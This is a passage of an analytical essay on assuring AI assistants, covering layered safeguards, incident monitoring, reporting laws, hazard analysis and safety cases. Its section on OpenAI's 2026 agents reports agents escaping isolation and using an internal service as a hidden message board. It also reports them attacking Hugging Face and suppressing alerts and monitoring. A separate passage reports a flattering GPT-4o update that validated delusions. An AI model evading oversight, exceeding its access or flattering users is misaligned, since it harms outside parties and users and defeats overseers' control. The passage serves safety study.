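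People probably make more varied mistakes than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But a human reviewer's independence depends on the review procedure. If she sees only the conversations that a classifier has flagged, she can't catch any that it missed. The developer should also send her some unflagged conversations chosen at random, and withhold the classifier's verdict until she has recorded her own.

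### What a developer would have to publish

A developer that multiplies its layers' miss rates to estimate how often they all miss should give the public evidence that the layers fail independently. Describing how differently they work isn't enough.

The basic test would run the same harmful conversations through every layer, even those an earlier layer had already blocked, because otherwise nobody could tell what the later layers would have missed. The developer would then publish how many conversations got past each layer, each pair of layers and all the layers.

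Testing whether the layers fail together is feasible at moderate miss rates. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of 10,000 test conversations. If they fail independently, about 10 conversations should get past all three. If a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that makes all three fail, about 107 should. If 10 got past in the test, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.17% of such conversations get past all three layers.

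The developer should also run the conversations without safeguards, as Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend, because a layer may seem effective when it only blocks requests the model would have refused anyway. The developer should break down the results by type of harm, by language and by how readily the unprotected model complies, since layers that fail independently on average may all miss the same small group of cases.

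Ghanem proposes a ratio to test whether a model that checks another's advice fails independently of it. Testers divide how often the checker misses the other model's errors by how often it misses errors from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If a checker misses 40% of an assistant's medical errors but only 20% of comparable errors written by doctors, the ratio is 2.

Outside testers would then have to attack the finished assistant with several methods and report which attacks succeeded and which honest requests it refused. After any update that could affect how the layers work together, the developer would need to publish new results and a list of the data, models and software that the layers share.

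Even all this would not justify a claim of extreme reliability. Suppose three layers each miss 1 in 200 requests. To claim that all three miss the same request only one time in a million, a developer would have to show that no more than about one in 6,000 of each layer's misses has a common cause. The developer could not show this by testing, because joint failures would be too rare to observe, as Butler and Finelli found for life-critical software.

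Evidence will be scarcest for harm that builds up over weeks, because realistic test conversations of that length are hard to collect. For such harm, the developer may have to assume that the layers fail together and include at least one layer that doesn't depend on recognising the user's condition, such as a time limit.

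## Monitoring incidents after release and correcting the product

Some faults in an AI assistant will appear only in use. Nobody can foresee everything a billion people will type, and pre-release tests can't reproduce months of nightly conversations. Supporters of incident monitoring accept that faulty products will sometimes reach the public, and want developers to notice the harm early, find its cause and correct the product before many more people suffer.

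Software is well suited to correction after release, because a developer that runs an assistant on its own computers can restore an earlier version for everyone in about a day. It can't do this for a model that people have downloaded. But the developer first has to know that something is wrong, so the value of monitoring depends mainly on how much of the harm somebody detects and how soon.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

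On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

The FAA started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which can't punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works like this:

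1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant describes what happened or nearly happened. The form asks for a name and telephone number so that an analyst can call with questions.

2. Analysts with long experience in aviation read the report within days and decide how urgent the hazard is.

3. If somebody needs to act, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can remove the hazard, such as an airport or a manufacturer. NASA can't order anyone to do so.

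4. NASA sends the part of the form that identifies the reporter back to them, takes out other identifying details, and adds the rest to a public database.

5. Researchers look for patterns across the reports, and a monthly newsletter passes the lessons on to pilots.

In return for reports, the FAA won't use them as evidence against the people who sent them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

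NASA has received about two million reports and maintains that it has never revealed who filed one. It's hard to say how many accidents these reports have prevented. A team from the American government and airline industry that studies accident and incident data credits its recommendations with much of an 83% fall in the risk of death on commercial flights between 1998 and 2008, but the team has no comparison group of airlines that ignored the recommendations.

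Many events also go unreported. Between 2001 and 2004, NASA interviewed about 24,000 airline pilots by telephone. The interviews reportedly revealed at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway incursions as the government's other monitoring systems had recorded, although reviewers later criticised the survey's methods. NASA warns researchers not to use ASRS reports to calculate how often events happen. One report can be enough to identify a confusing chart, but even thousands of reports can't show whether such mistakes are becoming more common.

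### How regulators find a drug's side effects

A drug trial with a few thousand volunteers will often miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, so regulators keep monitoring the drug after it goes on sale. In the United States, doctors and patients can report a suspected reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must report it within 15 days.

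The FDA usually doesn't know how many people have taken a drug and had no trouble, so it can't calculate a rate of harm from the reports. Analysts instead look for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. If *a* reports on the drug mention the reaction and *b* don't, while *c* reports on all other drugs mention it and *d* don't, the proportional reporting ratio is

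[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

Suppose that 25 of a drug's 500 reports mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports on other drugs. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the ratio is 5. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal worth investigating if there are at least three cases and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation. Specialists then read the cases and look for confirmation in medical records or new studies. If they find the drug responsible, the regulator can change the label, restrict who may take it, or have it withdrawn.

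Monitoring after release worked well for RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach infection in babies that went on sale in the United States in 1998. In its trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated babies had a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 others. That difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases after about 1.5 million doses. Health officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies put the risk at about one in 10,000.

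The painkiller Vioxx was on the market from 1999 to 2004, although it increased the risk of heart attacks. Many of the people who took it were older and had arthritis. Heart attacks are common in this group, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug for any particular one. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it after a randomised trial showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo. Reports are much better at revealing a strange new harm than an increase in a common one. This limits their use for monitoring AI assistants, because suicide, delusions and bad financial decisions were all common before chatbots existed.

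In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of the reporting of adverse drug reactions and found that a median of 94% went unreported. Doctors are busy, and many assume that somebody already knows about the problem.

### Why reports from users are not enough

Suppose an assistant seriously harms 1,000 people a week and, as with drugs, 6% of cases are reported. The developer receives about 60 reports a week. If an update then increases the number of cases by 20%, to 1,200, the developer receives about 72 reports, 12 more than usual.

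If a developer receives an average of 60 incident reports a week, the weekly number will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √60, or nearly 8. Even if nothing has changed, a week with 72 or more reports will come up about once in 14 weeks, so a developer that investigates every such week will have three or four false alarms a year. If it waits for a week with at least 76 reports, false alarms will come only about once every nine months, but if the average rises to 72, only about one week in three will reach that threshold.

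The change is much clearer over four weeks, when the developer receives 288 reports instead of the expected 240, a difference of about three standard deviations. By then the update has harmed 800 extra people. Even a clear increase might only mean that a news story has prompted more people to report. The developer would also receive 72 reports a week if the harm stayed the same and the reporting rate rose from 6% to 7.2%. If half of all cases were reported, weekly reports would rise from 500 to 600, which is far outside normal variation, and one week would be enough to detect the increase.

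Users of an assistant may well report less than 6% of the harm. A pilot usually knows when he has nearly hit another aircraft, but someone who believes a wrong dose is correct won't know to report it, and a fraudster won't report that the assistant helped him. Sometimes nobody who could report the harm knows that an assistant was involved. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. Neither her parents nor her therapist knew that she was suicidal. Months later, a friend looked at her laptop, and her parents learned that she had discussed it at length with ChatGPT.

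### Automated analysis and public databases

An AI developer can search for signs of harm without waiting for a complaint because its software processes every conversation, whereas a drug company can't watch patients take its pills. Classifiers can count known problems, such as expressions of suicidal intent. To find unknown ones, Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it described in 2024. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, groups similar ones and describes each group, so that staff can study how people use the assistant without reading their messages. Clio protects privacy partly by hiding groups with too few users, so it can also hide a rare but deadly failure.

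The developer can't see what happens to users after they close the window. A conversation may contain a wrong dose, but the developer doesn't know whether anyone took it. To find out, it would need follow-up from users, doctors or coroners, and doctors and coroners seldom have a record of the conversation.

People outside the companies learn about incidents largely from the news. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and now lists more than 1,000 incidents, accepts submissions from the public. Its editors group reports of the same event and link each report to its source. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software searches news from around the world and classifies events by features such as the kind of harm and the industry.

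Both are useful to a developer that wants to know what has gone wrong elsewhere, or to a regulator looking for types of harm it hadn't considered. They can't show how common a harm is, because journalists are more likely to cover a teenager's death than a missed tax deadline. The reports also often don't identify the version of the assistant, so analysts can't calculate the equivalent of a proportional reporting ratio, which would show whether an unusually large share of the complaints about one update concern, say, the assistant encouraging delusions.

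### What the law makes developers report

Lawmakers have begun to require incident reports directly from developers. The EU AI Act imposes two reporting duties. One covers high-risk systems and will have little practical effect until the postponed rules on them begin to apply in December 2027. The other, in force since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

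California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also apply to developers of the most capable models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish |
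| EU code of practice, most capable models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
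| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |

The American reporting triggers leave out most of the harm that assistants do in conversation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If one user kills himself after an assistant encourages him to, the developer probably doesn't have to report it under SB 53, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it in the sense the law intends. The EU code calls for a report of the same death within ten days if the model contributed to it, even indirectly.

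California's earlier law on companion chatbots fills part of the gap. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the data. But a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at detecting it, so it's hard to learn much about safety from the data.

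The reporting deadlines mostly start when the developer discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. A developer that monitors badly can therefore comply with the law for months while harm continues. Drug companies have a similar incentive not to look hard for problems, and regulators reduce it by inspecting the companies' monitoring systems as well as counting their reports.

### The update that flattered users

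On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version agreed with users too readily and praised almost anything they suggested. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery under control.

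The update did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured flattery. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

The release was complete on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, staff monitoring user feedback and internal data could see the problem. That night they changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints, including examples of the model supporting delusions.

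Supporters of monitoring can fairly count this as a success. Hundreds of millions of people had access to a faulty product, and OpenAI corrected it within five days. It then added a check for flattery to its release tests and committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a launch.

The fault was unusually easy to spot, though, because it affected all sorts of conversations and users could post the ridiculous compliments online. OpenAI's own trial had missed it because the fault itself made users satisfied. A developer that monitors an assistant mainly through ratings and hours of use may mistake users' growing dependence on it for an improvement.

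Harm from long conversations with GPT-4o took much longer to emerge. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, lists at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025, though these links don't show that the conversations caused the deaths. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o. The company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Restoring the version from before 25 April did not address these weaknesses.

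### Estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The numbers of people below apply those shares to the more than 800 million weekly users reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. Some people are counted in more than one row.

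| Sign | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Such rare signs are hard to count. Suppose 1,500 of a million users have suicidal intent, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 1,350 users who have such intent and nearly 10,000 who don't. Counting the flags would put the share at 1.1%, more than seven times the true figure of 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in its methods can change the results considerably, and that future estimates may not be comparable.

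The estimates don't measure how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found help through it. To judge the product, we need to know how often it responds badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't state the rate itself. A 65% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people each received one response a week, the first would leave 42,000 bad responses a week and the second 4,200.

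In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the 9% failure rate doesn't represent ordinary use. It also made such tests a standard part of later releases. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, it built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests from cases that its models had not yet handled well. Monitoring should work this way, with each failure in use becoming a test for the next version.

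Later figures don't fill this gap. In August 2026, NPR was still using the 2025 figure for the share of users who express suicidal plans or intent each week, which comes to more than 1.35 million people out of 900 million users. In October 2026, Digital Trends reported OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Transluce found that the recent GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Both results suggest progress, but neither measures harm among actual users.

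OpenAI's first report on teenagers, also from October 2026, has a similar weakness. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. Many chats end within five minutes anyway, so the reminder may have had little effect. OpenAI could measure its effect by withholding it from a random group.

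On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published its own test of ChatGPT for Teens, a version that can alert parents to conversations about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. It set up more than a dozen accounts and held such conversations on them. None of the accounts produced a timely alert, and only those with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any. OpenAI objected that linking a parent's account and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough. The sample is small, but such tests are cheap and can check whether alerts work before a child depends on them.

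### OpenAI's agents in 2026

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during OpenAI's training and testing, so the victims weren't users. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and was supposed to have isolated the agents from the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, apparently to find solutions to the test.

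OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reconstructs how the warning signs built up:

- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in Artifactory, an internal service for distributing software packages. Agents went on to use the service as an unauthorised message board.

- On 26 May an agent used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour, but the people who later responded to the security problem didn't know about the message board.

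- On 4 July the agents' activity made Artifactory crash. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed.

- By 8 July agents had rebuilt the message board and regained access to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

- On 19 July an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate.

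Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems first, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI got in touch that day to ask about it. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' involvement the next day.

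The delays are much longer than in the case of GPT-4o, especially if one starts counting from the first sign of trouble.

| Event | Began | OpenAI noticed | OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 29 April |
| Agents' unauthorised messages | 12 May 2026 | Late May | August |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | 21 July |

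The two months before the attack resemble the flight before the first 737 MAX crash. In both cases, somebody saw the near miss but the information didn't reach the people who decided whether to carry on, so a better alarm wouldn't have solved the problem. OpenAI needed someone with the authority to stop the tests whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, and a rule that staff had to tell that person. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research could explain little about the failure because OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out.

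Outsiders discovered another episode. On 4 September the safety research group Nightingale published evidence of roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness even when unsure how much an incident mattered.

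On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. No court has ruled on the claims. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the cases it had identified.

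The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If so, agents were intruding on other people's systems weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Another allegation is that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. Because an agent can do a great deal in two hours, detection of an unauthorised action has to trigger an automatic stop, and people can decide afterwards whether to resume. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After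 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that OpenAI had itself reported in October that internal agents were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which leaves monitoring software little protection against those agents.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found their own systems breaking into places they shouldn't have. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

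The lawsuit also shows how punishment can conflict with reporting. Its most damaging number came from OpenAI's own answers to investigators, and other developers may conclude that it's safer not to count their incidents. Aviation handles this conflict with separate channels. Pilots can report mistakes and near misses in confidence, but accidents and crimes can still be investigated and punished. Similarly, AI engineers could report near misses to a body that has no enforcement powers, removes names from the reports and warns other developers. This protection would not cover an attack on another company's servers. Such a body might have been useful in late May, when one team at OpenAI had seen what the agents were doing. It would also help if there is any truth in California's allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

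### Who suffers the first harm

Critics object that monitoring treats the public as test subjects. Someone has to be harmed, or nearly harmed, before the developer learns anything, and a correction doesn't help that person. Volunteers in a drug trial know they are taking a risk and have doctors watching over them, whereas most people who receive a new version of an assistant don't know it has changed. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

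Supporters reply that a developer can release a new version to a small share of users first, look for harm, and extend the release only if the results are acceptable. Suppose a new fault harms one person in every 10,000 conversations, and a billion users each hold twelve conversations a week. Releasing the update to everyone at once would harm about 170,000 people on the first day, while starting with 0.01% of conversations would harm about 17.

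Staged release can therefore prevent nearly all the harm from such a fault, but only if the developer notices the 17 cases. At a reporting rate of 6%, it would expect only one report, which is easy to overlook. It therefore has to do its own search of the 170,000 first-stage conversations, using highly sensitive classifiers and people to check what they flag. It should also decide beforehand which results will stop the release, because managers facing a launch date can easily find a reason to dismiss a few bad conversations.

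The GPT-4o update passed a small trial of this kind because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model. A short trial also can't reveal harm that takes six weeks to develop. The developer could keep some users on each stage for months, but then it would have to slow down its updates or run many versions at once. Medicines regulators face the same limit, so they watch new products more closely after approval. In Britain, for instance, these medicines carry an inverted black triangle on the leaflet, and the regulator asks doctors and patients to report any suspected reaction to them, however minor.

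Consent is easier to arrange, because developers can ask users to opt in to early testing. OpenAI said it might offer this after it withdrew its update. Adults who volunteer for an unfinished version can reasonably accept more risk than a child who opens the app for homework. But volunteers are probably also more experienced and less vulnerable than the average user, so a good result among them is only weak evidence about the people most at risk. The developer could next release the version to all adults, and then to children, with human staff ready when children get access.

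Staging doesn't answer the objection when the victims are outsiders. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Learning from the result doesn't justify exposing others to such risks, so a developer has to contain the agents first.

### Data that would show whether monitoring works

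A developer that finds and corrects many faults may have been careless and had more of them to find, so researchers first need to estimate how much harm its monitoring misses. They can do this by comparing two separate ways of finding harm. Suppose a classifier finds 600 harmful conversations in a week, users report 60, and 36 appear in both groups. The classifier found 36 of the 60 reported cases, or 60%. If it finds the same share of the unreported ones, the total is 600/0.6, or 1,000. In general, if the two methods find *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases, with *m* found by both, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, so an outside team should also review a random sample of conversations that neither method flagged.

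Developers could also test their monitoring with drills. Staff or outsiders would act out incidents agreed in advance on ordinary accounts, as Common Sense Media did, without telling the people on duty. For each drill, the developer would record how long it took to notice the problem and how much longer it took to stop it. For real incidents, it would publish when the event began, when anyone in the company first noticed it, when the harm stopped, and when the public learned of it. An outside assessor would have to check these dates against the company's internal messages, because companies will be tempted to give the day a manager heard about an incident as the day they discovered it.

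None of this would show that monitoring reduces harm. To test that, when monitoring reveals a problem and nobody is sure whether the proposed correction helps, developers should give it to a randomly chosen half of users a week before the others. Clinicians would then judge conversations from both groups without knowing which group each came from. If 2% of the replies to people in distress are harmful and the correction halves that, about 2,300 conversations from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all once would take under 800 hours. Each conversation would need several reviewers, because the clinicians in OpenAI's 2025 study agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Where a correction is obviously needed, as with a wrong dose, the developer should give it to everybody at once.

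Researchers would also have to ask consenting users some weeks later what they did and how they are, because a better reply doesn't always lead to a better outcome. If corrected versions consistently led to less harm, and the same faults seldom came back in later updates, monitoring would deserve much of the trust its supporters place in it. If developers found faults faster every year but the total harm didn't fall, updates would be introducing new faults as quickly as developers fixed old ones. Developers would then have to release updates less often, even if they could withdraw them quickly.

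## Assuring a whole system for a stated purpose, from medicine to general assistants

Monitoring can reveal that users are being harmed, but someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Systems-safety engineers doubt that anyone can decide this for a model or filter alone. They see safety as a property of a whole system in a given use, and that system includes the people, instructions and organisations around the software.

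Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, is the best-known advocate of this view. In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, she urges engineers to focus less on making components reliable and more on keeping the whole system's behaviour within safe limits. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises her accident model as tracing most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems to unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than broken parts. The 737 MAX crashes partly fit this model, because although a sensor gave false readings, MCAS acted on them as programmed.

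Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in critical systems, apply the same view to AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that people have started trying to assure "safe AI" when they should be assuring the "safe use of AI". Their *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) opens with two questions, what the system is and how good it has to be. Someone who answers "a language model" to the first can't answer the second, because one wrong answer in 1,000 is harmless in film recommendations but unacceptable in insulin doses.

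Bloomfield and Rushby also argue, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), that when people need very high confidence, engineers must thoroughly understand how critical components work. Engineers can't understand a large trained network this well, so Bloomfield and Rushby would guard it with simpler parts. In an example from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a sensor uses machine learning but its guards don't, because engineers might be unable to verify guards that did.

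If these engineers are right, no single practice is enough. A certified classifier protects nobody if the deployer doesn't connect it properly, and a trained nurse can't stop an answer she never sees. The engineers also conclude that nobody can assure a product that has no stated purpose. In the usual procedure, which Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, engineers draw a boundary around the system, then state its operating conditions and intended use. They will overlook some risks if the boundary is too tight, and will have to answer for things they can't control if it is too wide. When a product is meant for everything, they have no specific use to help them decide which hazards count.

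Taken literally, that conclusion is too strong. A kitchen knife has many purposes, and safety officials can still judge it by its foreseeable uses. But a knife can hurt people in only a few well-known ways. The developer of a general assistant would have to find the foreseeable uses with serious hazards and show that the assistant is safe enough in each.

### How engineers look for hazards

A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm. Older methods of analysis take one part at a time and ask what would happen if it broke. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also covers accidents in which every part works. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, analysts describe the system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which acts on something below it and receives feedback. Applied to an assistant whose user may be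 suicidal, the analysis could go like this:

1. The analysts name the loss they want to prevent, which is that the user dies or is injured. One hazard is that the user is at risk while the assistant treats the conversation as an ordinary one.

2. They draw the controllers. The developer controls the model and its instructions, the assistant influences the user through its replies, and the user's messages are the feedback.

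3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. Suppose the action is urging the user to contact someone. The assistant could fail to do it, do it when it is dangerous (if the person it suggests is abusing the user), do it too late, or stop too soon because the user has changed the subject.

4. They work out how each of these could happen. For example, the software may drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones, including the message in which the user mentioned pills.

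5. They turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "once a user has expressed suicidal intent, the assistant must take it into account for the rest of the conversation."

Constraints can also cover updates. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes one that applies when a model becomes more capable than its safeguards were designed to handle. The system must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

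All this takes skilled labour. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method start with one or two people analysing a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that uses a language model to do some of the work, then applies STPA to the tool itself. This revealed new hazards, such as emailing a report that still has unresolved errors.

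### What a safety case adds

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, while a safety case is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes relevant facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The top claim is about a whole system in use. One example, for the US Department of Defense in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while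 operating within its defined scope".

Lee and colleagues say AI models are difficult to assure because they are unpredictable and frequently updated, and because there is often no agreed right answer to test them against. Without one, the case has to compare the system with whatever people used before.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was supposed to identify such fire risks. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

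Language models make it easier to produce a convincing document that nobody understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that the person who approves a system must write down what they do and don't understand about it. They would have to be able to explain the case for its safety, reason with it, use it to predict what will happen, challenge it and revise it. Barrett's team worked through the method on two scenarios but haven't yet shown that their proposed tests measure a manager's understanding. A simple version of the method would have caught one error at Boeing, where the stabiliser's safety assessment still described the old limit on MCAS.

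### A small safety case for suicidal users

Suppose a developer wants to show that its assistant doesn't make things worse for people in a suicidal crisis. It limits the case to one version of the assistant and to adults in one country who write in English. The top claim is that such a person's risk of suicide or self-injury is no higher after talking to the assistant than it would have been without it.

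| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant encourages the user or describes a method | It does neither, even after hours of conversation | Long simulated conversations judged by clinicians, and attacks by outside testers | Simulated users may not behave like people in despair |
| The assistant doesn't notice that the user is at risk | It recognises nearly all users at risk, including those who only hint | Real conversations, used with consent, that clinicians label without knowing the assistant's verdict | Clinicians can't label a risk that the user never reveals |
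| The user talks to the assistant instead of someone who could help | Users contact other people at least as often as they would have otherwise | A trial that follows volunteers for several weeks | People who volunteer may be less isolated than those who don't |
| A refusal or fixed message makes the user feel rejected | Safety messages rarely leave users feeling worse | Random variation of the messages, with a short question afterwards | The users who feel most rejected leave without answering |
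| An update removes a protection | No new version reaches users before the developer renews the evidence above | Release records, and an assessor who repeats the tests | The version that the assessor tested may not be the one in use |

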